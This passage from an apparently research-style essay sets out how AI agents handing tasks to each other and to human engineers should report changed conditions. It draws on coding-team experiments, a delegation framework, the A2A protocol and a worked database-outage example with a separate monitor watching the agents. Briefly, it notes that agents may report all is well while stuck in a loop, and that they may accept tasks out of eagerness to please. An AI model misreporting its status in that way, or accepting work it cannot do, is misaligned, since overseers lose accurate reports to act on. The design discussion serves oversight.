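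The other tests measured token use in simulations of four agents sharing three documents. Invalidation used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than sending every document to every agent at every step. The reduction was smaller when the documents changed more often. The simulations did not use language models, so they do not show whether agents with fresher documents do better work or how many tokens a real system would save.

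Cache invalidation also works better for a shared document than for an inherited conversation. The framework can make an agent fetch a new version of a plan, but text already in a model's context stays there unless the framework removes it. The experiments with repeated conclusions showed that old text can mislead a small model even after the correct text has arrived. The service sends a notice only when someone edits the document, so if the parent learns that the plan is wrong but does not change it, every copy still counts as valid.

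### More messages in coding teams

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested letting agents message each other whenever they had news. In each of 200 programming tasks, a team had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it could not see. Hidden tests then scored the result.

A lead agent divided the work among worker agents. Each new worker received only its assignment, not the lead's conversation. Normally, the lead and a worker exchanged information only when the lead assigned the work and when the worker finished. For this experiment, the researchers added a tool that let any agent message any other agent that was still working.

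The teams used three GPT-5.6 models, listed here from most to least capable: Sol, Terra and Luna. The table shows results for teams whose lead had full instructions for planning, writing and checking the program with its workers. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Lead and workers | Messages per task, worker to lead | Messages per task, lead to worker | Workers' calls that failed | Change in score, in points |
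|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 12.4 | 1.2 | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra and Luna | 12.8 | 1.2 | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

Messaging did not clearly help any team, and the teams with Luna workers lost points. About half of those workers' messaging calls failed, usually because the worker put the recipient's name in the wrong field or wrote to an agent that did not exist. The failed calls may have distracted the workers from their programming, but the experiment did not rule out other causes of the lost points.

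### Status reports and changed conditions

Most of the messages were progress reports from workers to the lead, which would receive each worker's result anyway. When the lead had only brief instructions, Sol's workers typically sent these reports about four-fifths of the way through their work. Workers following the rule for deciding whether to send a message would skip many of these reports, because the lead loses little by waiting a few minutes for the same information.

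The duty to update after delegation mainly concerns messages in the other direction, from the lead to its workers, and these were much rarer. The lead also had little to report, because the program the team had to copy never changed and no user withdrew a requirement. The study is therefore good evidence that routine reports can be useless or even harmful, but it does not show the same about warnings of worsening conditions.

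One kind of message did concern a changed condition. Workers sometimes overwrote the working copy of the program with their own version, which left them nothing to compare their work with. Under full instructions, they most often asked where to find the original, and the lead pointed them to another copy. Sol's lead replied to 74% of its workers' questions, typically within seconds, while Luna's replied to 9%. The receiver started these exchanges, and Samway and colleagues did not measure their effect on the score separately. But a worker that cannot find the original program has a much stronger reason to send a message than one that is 80% finished.

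A lead can also avoid some updates by stopping work until its workers finish, because its own plan cannot change in the meantime. With brief instructions, Sol teams whose lead waited scored about six points higher than teams whose lead carried on, but took 6.5 minutes per task instead of 2.6. The leads that carried on often used partial results or ended the task before their workers had finished. The difference in scores disappeared when leads were instructed to collect every report first. Waiting does not help if the change comes from outside, because a waiting lead may not notice that a user has cancelled a requirement.

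If a Luna worker were the first to find that a file was damaged or a permission had expired, its call to warn the lead could fail for the same reason as its calls to report progress, and the lead would carry on as if nothing had changed.

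## Writing the duty for automated agents

A rule for AI agents must specify what an agent has to report, and it needs software that can deliver the report. Published proposals and current software already provide some of this, but mostly for reports from the agent doing the work back to the one that delegated it. The duty to update requires reports in the other direction.

### Proposals for delegating to agents

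*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for passing tasks between AI agents and people. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, so the two parties have to agree on roles, limits and reporting before the work starts. Their agreement would set how often the receiver reports, and the receiver could also announce events, such as reaching a checkpoint or running short of a resource.

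The framework lists changes that should make the sender reconsider the arrangement. The sender's own instructions may change, an outside service may fail, or a more urgent task may arrive. The receiver may also slow down, overspend or stop answering. If the work is reversible, the sender can automatically give it to another agent. If an important task fails irreversibly, the sender must stop the work or call a person.

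A receiver that keeps the task would need to hear about many of these changes. Tomašev and colleagues treat them mainly as reasons to cancel or reassign work, and say little about how to tell the receiver what has changed or check that it understood.

Tomašev and colleagues say that if agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C, B answers to A for what C does. By the same logic, B should have to pass A's corrections on to C, since A may not know that C exists. For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. They did not test any of these ideas.

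Who can enforce such rules depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company that runs both agents can make its software block an action until the receiver has read the latest update. Two companies would need to agree on that rule in advance. On the open internet, a sender can do little more than publish its correction and avoid agents that do not confirm it.

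*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) presents a design for handing a task from a failing agent to a person. A second, smaller agent watches the first and hands the task over if the first keeps repeating an action, takes unusually long, or faces a decision beyond its abilities. The person gets the original request, the conversation log, any partial results, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped.

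In Xu's test, the monitored agent succeeded in 84% of 517 runs, compared with 76% of 512 runs without a monitor. But the monitor handed over only three times, and only one of those runs succeeded, so handoffs cannot explain the 44 extra successes. Even the monitored runs took about 0.0001 seconds on average, far too little time for a language model to write a reply, so the test probably simulated the agent's work. The design is still useful because it does not depend on a failing agent detecting its own problems.

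### What the A2A protocol provides

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a set of rules and message formats that lets one agent delegate a task to another, even if different companies built them. Google published it in April 2025, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three ways for the sender to follow the task. The sender can repeatedly request the status, hold a connection open, or register a web address where the receiver posts updates.

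Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the protocol's messages. Its status updates go from the receiver to the sender. The sender can update the receiver by sending an ordinary message labelled with the task's identifier, but the protocol does not specify when the sender should do this.

| Part of the duty | What A2A provides | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the receiver | Messages about a running task; cancellation | Triggers and time limits |
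| Acknowledgement | Confirmation that a message or task arrived | Evidence that the receiver understood |
| Refusal | A "rejected" state, available at the start or later | Who takes the task next |
| Approval | A state that pauses the task until someone authorises it | Who can approve, and under what conditions |
| Record | Message history and timestamped status | Storage that survives a failure |

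The definitions have no dedicated field for the task's current owner, a deadline or a confirmation of understanding. A designer could put these in the free-form metadata or write an extension to the protocol. An agent can require agents that send it work to support an extension, so a company could make the duty to update a condition of using its agents.

A2A also makes late corrections awkward. A finished task accepts no more messages, so a sender that discovers an error must open a new task, which can refer to the old one. By default, the sender's call does not return until the receiver finishes or needs input, and a sender that waits may miss changes it should report. It can avoid this by asking the call to return immediately.

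Ghumare warns that the software development kits (SDKs) that implement A2A store tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them. A restart also erases the web address for updates if it is stored only in memory. The SDKs offer database storage as an alternative.

### Eight clauses and an example

A specification for the duty to update needs eight clauses:

1. *Owner.* Who is responsible for the task at each stage.
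2. *Triggers.* Which changes require an update.
3. *Content.* What the update has to contain.
4. *Time limit.* How soon the sender must send it.
5. *Acknowledgement.* What the receiver must confirm.
6. *Fallback.* What happens if no confirmation comes.
7. *End.* When the sender can stop watching and reporting.
8. *Record.* What the system keeps, and where.

Suppose an online shop's payment service starts to fail. Agent A, a general repair agent, restarts the payment servers without success and then suspects the database. At 02:10, when 2% of payments are failing, it briefs Agent B, a database specialist.

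The shop's standby copy of the database is running 20 seconds behind the original. A's briefing includes the blocker that nobody may switch to the standby until it contains every order. B accepts the task at 02:11 but has another job to finish, so the agents set the transfer point for 02:16.

### One owner at a time

A owns the repair until the transfer point, and B owns it afterwards. The software enforces this by letting only the owner change the service. While B waits, it can read the error rates but cannot start its own repair.

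Support for this clause comes from human handoffs, including the FAA's rule of one responsible controller per position and the confusion over Avianca's fuel. Using permissions to do the same job for agents is an inference, though it fits Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to grant access to critical systems only for the duration of the immediate task.

Both agents still need accurate information, but making them jointly responsible for it could let each rely on the other. The FAA's rule of equal responsibility for the briefing carries this risk. The two agents should therefore have different jobs. A must report changes, and B must read the current error rate for itself before its first action and question anything that does not match. If A fails to report and B fails to check, neither failure excuses the other.

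This still lets two agents look at the problem, so B may catch something A missed. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that clear roles limit the diffusion of responsibility, though nobody appears to have compared separate and shared duties in an experiment with agents.

### Choosing what to report

Documentation for an earlier version of A2A describes sending a notification after a "significant" task update. Like AMC PSO's advice to hospitals, this leaves the sender to decide what counts as significant. The shop can be more exact by requiring A to send an update if the error rate has doubled since the last figure B confirmed, if anyone has changed the service, or if a blocker has changed.

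At 02:12 the error rate reaches 3%, less than double the 2% in the briefing, so A sends nothing. At 02:13 it reaches 4%, so A reports it. A compares each reading with the last figure that B confirmed, not with its own previous reading. At 02:14 the standby database stops copying new orders. A must report this at once because it changes the blocker, even though the error rate has not doubled again.

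Air traffic control practice supports using numerical thresholds. The doubling threshold is only a guess, and the shop should adjust it by comparing the burden of sending a message with the loss if B acts without it.

A's update at 02:14 might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Revision | 3, replacing revision 2 |
| Time of reading | 02:14:05 |
| Change | The standby has stopped copying new orders |
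| Effect on the task | Waiting for the standby to catch up will not work |
| Stop | Do not switch to the standby |
| Until | The standby contains every order |
| Who can allow an exception | The on-call engineer |
| Permitted meanwhile | Pause the shop's sales reports to reduce the load on the database |

The last four rows are Sun and colleagues' blocker fields. The fourth row is there because B might know that the standby has stopped without realising that its plan can no longer work. The revision number tells B which information to discard. Sun and colleagues tested handoff notes, not updates to an agent already at work, so the claim that the same fields will help here is an inference.

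A might also protect itself by reporting everything, so that nobody could accuse it of leaving something out. If it sent a reading every ten seconds, B would get 36 messages between 02:10 and 02:16 instead of two. The hospital alarm study and the results from Samway and colleagues' coding teams are both reasons to avoid this.

The shop can put routine readings on a page that B consults when needed, with each update replacing the last. Burying a warning among routine readings should count as a failure to report it. The shop could also cap ordinary updates, but it should not cap updates about blockers, because the cap might suppress an important one. To stop A from evading the cap by calling everything a blocker, the software can reject any blocker that does not name a forbidden action and someone who can permit it.

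### When the receiver does not confirm

The shop gives A ten seconds to send an update after detecting a change. A then waits 15 seconds for a confirmation and, if none arrives, tries once more, so it needs 30 seconds to detect that B is not responding. If A sends an update at 02:15:45, it could still be waiting when B takes over at 02:16.

The transfer should therefore wait until B has confirmed the latest revision. Controllers follow a similar principle when they must resolve conflicts before transferring a pilot, as do ships' officers when they postpone a change of watch. The times are inferred, and a real team would have to measure how quickly its agents respond. It would also need to limit the postponement, because updates may keep arriving during a fast-moving failure. The software could call the on-call engineer after five minutes of delay.

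An automatic receipt, like the replies between air traffic control computers, is too weak an acknowledgement. B should return the revision number, repeat what it must not do and state its next action. If B replies that it will wait for the standby to catch up, A can tell that B has not understood the update.

Sun and colleagues found in their experiments that even a good reply does not guarantee that B will comply. The software should therefore check the latest revision again when B tries to switch databases, and refuse the switch if the blocker still applies. Checks at the point of action worked well in those experiments, but nobody has yet shown how well the log of revisions that Cai and colleagues proposed for agents already at work performs.

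If B does not confirm after the second attempt, A keeps the repair, withdraws its offer to B and turns to a backup agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar clause, in which a backup automatically takes over from an agent that misses a deadline to prove its progress. They also suggest waiting periods, so that a task doesn't bounce between agents that can barely do it. While A looks for another receiver, it should take only steps it can reverse, such as pausing the sales reports.

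When A resends an update, it must use the same revision number. The first copy may have arrived even if the reply did not, and B should not treat the second as a new change. A2A has the same problem with the notices a receiver posts. According to Ghumare, A2A requires the receiver to attempt delivery at least once and allows duplicates.

### When the sender is failing

All of this assumes that A is working, but A may crash, or get stuck in a loop while still reporting that all is well. An agent cannot reliably report its own failure, so the fallback clause needs a separate monitor, as in Xu's design.

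A sends the monitor a message every 30 seconds, based on a fresh reading of the service. If two messages in a row are missing, the monitor treats A as failed and finds another owner, as in the hospital ventilator example.

A label showing that A is "online" is much weaker evidence. EMQX's *mqtt transport*, a specification for carrying A2A messages, defines "online" to mean that the agent was reachable when it published its details. Other agents must treat the label as advisory. They can send a small test request before relying on A, but a reply shows only that A can answer, not that its account of the database is right. B's own reading of the error rate provides some protection against a wrong account.

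The repair could also end up with two owners, because A may lose its connection to the monitor but still be able to change the database. If the monitor immediately gives the repair to B, the two agents could undo each other's work. To prevent this, A's permission can expire after one minute unless the software renews it, and the monitor can wait for that before appointing B. A pilot's departure clearance lapses in a similar way, but combining an expiring permission with a monitor for agents is an inference.

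The monitor can also fail, most likely at the same moment as A if both run on the same servers. The shop should run the monitor on different servers and have a second system alert the engineer if the monitor stops reporting. This makes an unnoticed failure less likely but cannot rule it out.

### After the transfer

B confirms revision 3 and takes over at 02:16. A is still running a network test that will finish at 02:20. Under the end clause, A also reviews its own log for anything it left out or got wrong. A signs off after it sends the test result and any corrections and B confirms them.

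The review comes from the FAA's procedure for controllers, and the duty to forward the test result resembles a hospital's duty to forward late laboratory results. But software often shuts an agent down as soon as the agent delegates its work, so the shop must keep A running until A signs off, or have another program collect the result and forward it.

The clause also needs a time limit. If the test has not finished after 30 minutes, A can stop, and the test result should go to whoever owns the repair by then. That may no longer be B. Thirty minutes is arbitrary, but a fixed limit with a named recipient is better than the open-ended duty in the hospital rules.

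For each revision, the record lists when A took the reading, when A sent the update and when B confirmed it. It also lists each change of owner. Chemical plants' use of shift logs supports this clause. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, so that an investigator can trace a failure through a long chain of delegation.

The shop has to keep this record outside the failing database. It should also keep the record outside both agents' memory, because somebody may restart both agents during the repair.

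### Handing over to an engineer

B pauses the sales reports and then restarts the connection manager, the program that shares out access to the database. The errors return each time. By 02:25, B has restarted it four times with the same settings and 20% of payments are failing. The monitor detects the repetition and tells B to hand over to the on-call engineer, who is asleep.

She answers the page at 02:28. Her answer shows that she is awake, but not that she understands the failure, so B remains the owner. Like a driver after a takeover request, she needs time to work out what is happening. The simulator studies can't be used to estimate how long this takes someone who has just woken up, but several minutes seems likely. Ownership should transfer when she says she is ready, rather than after a fixed time.

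B must keep the service as stable as it can while she reads. Like control room workers during a briefing, it puts off any action that can wait. It takes only reversible steps and tells her about each one.

The briefing can still go out of date even if B does nothing. When B wrote it at 02:25, switching to the standby would have lost 11 minutes of orders, because the standby had stopped copying at 02:14. At 02:36, just as the engineer is about to take over, switching would lose 22 minutes. The loss has doubled, so B must tell her before she accepts. She may have been planning to switch because she thought losing 11 minutes of orders was acceptable.

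Unlike B, she has the authority to allow the switch, but her approval can also become stale. If she had approved it at 02:28, she would have accepted the loss of 14 minutes of orders. If she approved it on the condition that the loss stays below 15 minutes, the software would cancel her approval at 02:29. Similarly, in A2A, an agent that pauses a task to get authorisation must not assume that the credential it obtains covers later messages about the same task (as Ghumare explains).

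Her attention is more limited than an agent's. B can search a long log in seconds, but she needs one screen that shows the stop condition, the current error rate, what the agents have tried, and the decision she has to make. Changes that do not affect her decision can appear on the screen without an alarm.

B therefore has to judge whether a change deserves an interruption. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the "activation problem" and gives the example of an assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a health alert and messages about a school event. The assistant should raise the work warning first, unless the messages report an injured child. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests, but the example shows why a fixed ranking of message types may fail.

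Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests for approval may start approving them by habit. They suggest letting routine steps proceed and demanding more thought, such as a written reason, when the situation is uncertain. For the engineer, that would mean making one careful decision about the standby instead of answering a request each time B wants to pause a report.

She must also be able to refuse, since she may lack access to the database or think that the repair needs two people. If she refuses, B keeps the task and pages the backup engineer. Her silence must never count as acceptance. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control mainly serves to take the blame. The software should therefore check that she can log in and make changes before it records her as the owner.

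Agents also need the right to refuse, and A2A allows them to reject a task even after starting it. But Tomašev and colleagues note that language models may be reluctant to challenge a request, because they tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. An agent's acceptance may therefore be weaker evidence that it can do the work than an engineer's acceptance would be.

The two handoffs use the same eight clauses with different settings. All the times and thresholds are illustrations.

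| Clause | A hands over to B | B hands over to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A, until B confirms the latest revision and takes over | B, until she accepts and has working access |
| Triggers | A figure doubles, someone changes the service, or a blocker changes | The same, but B interrupts her only if the change affects her decision |
| Content | Fixed fields, with a link to the full log | One screen, with the decision she must make at the top |
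| Time limit | Ten seconds after A detects the change | Ten seconds to update the screen; urgent changes also by telephone |
| Acknowledgement | Revision number, stop condition and next action | Her own account of the problem and what she will do first |
| Fallback | Try again, then use a backup agent, then page the engineer | Page the backup engineer after five minutes; if neither accepts by 02:45, stop taking payments |
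| End | A reviews its log, sends late results and signs off | B stays available for questions until she releases it |
| Record | Revisions, confirmations and changes of owner, stored outside the failing database | The same, plus any refusal and the limits on any approval |
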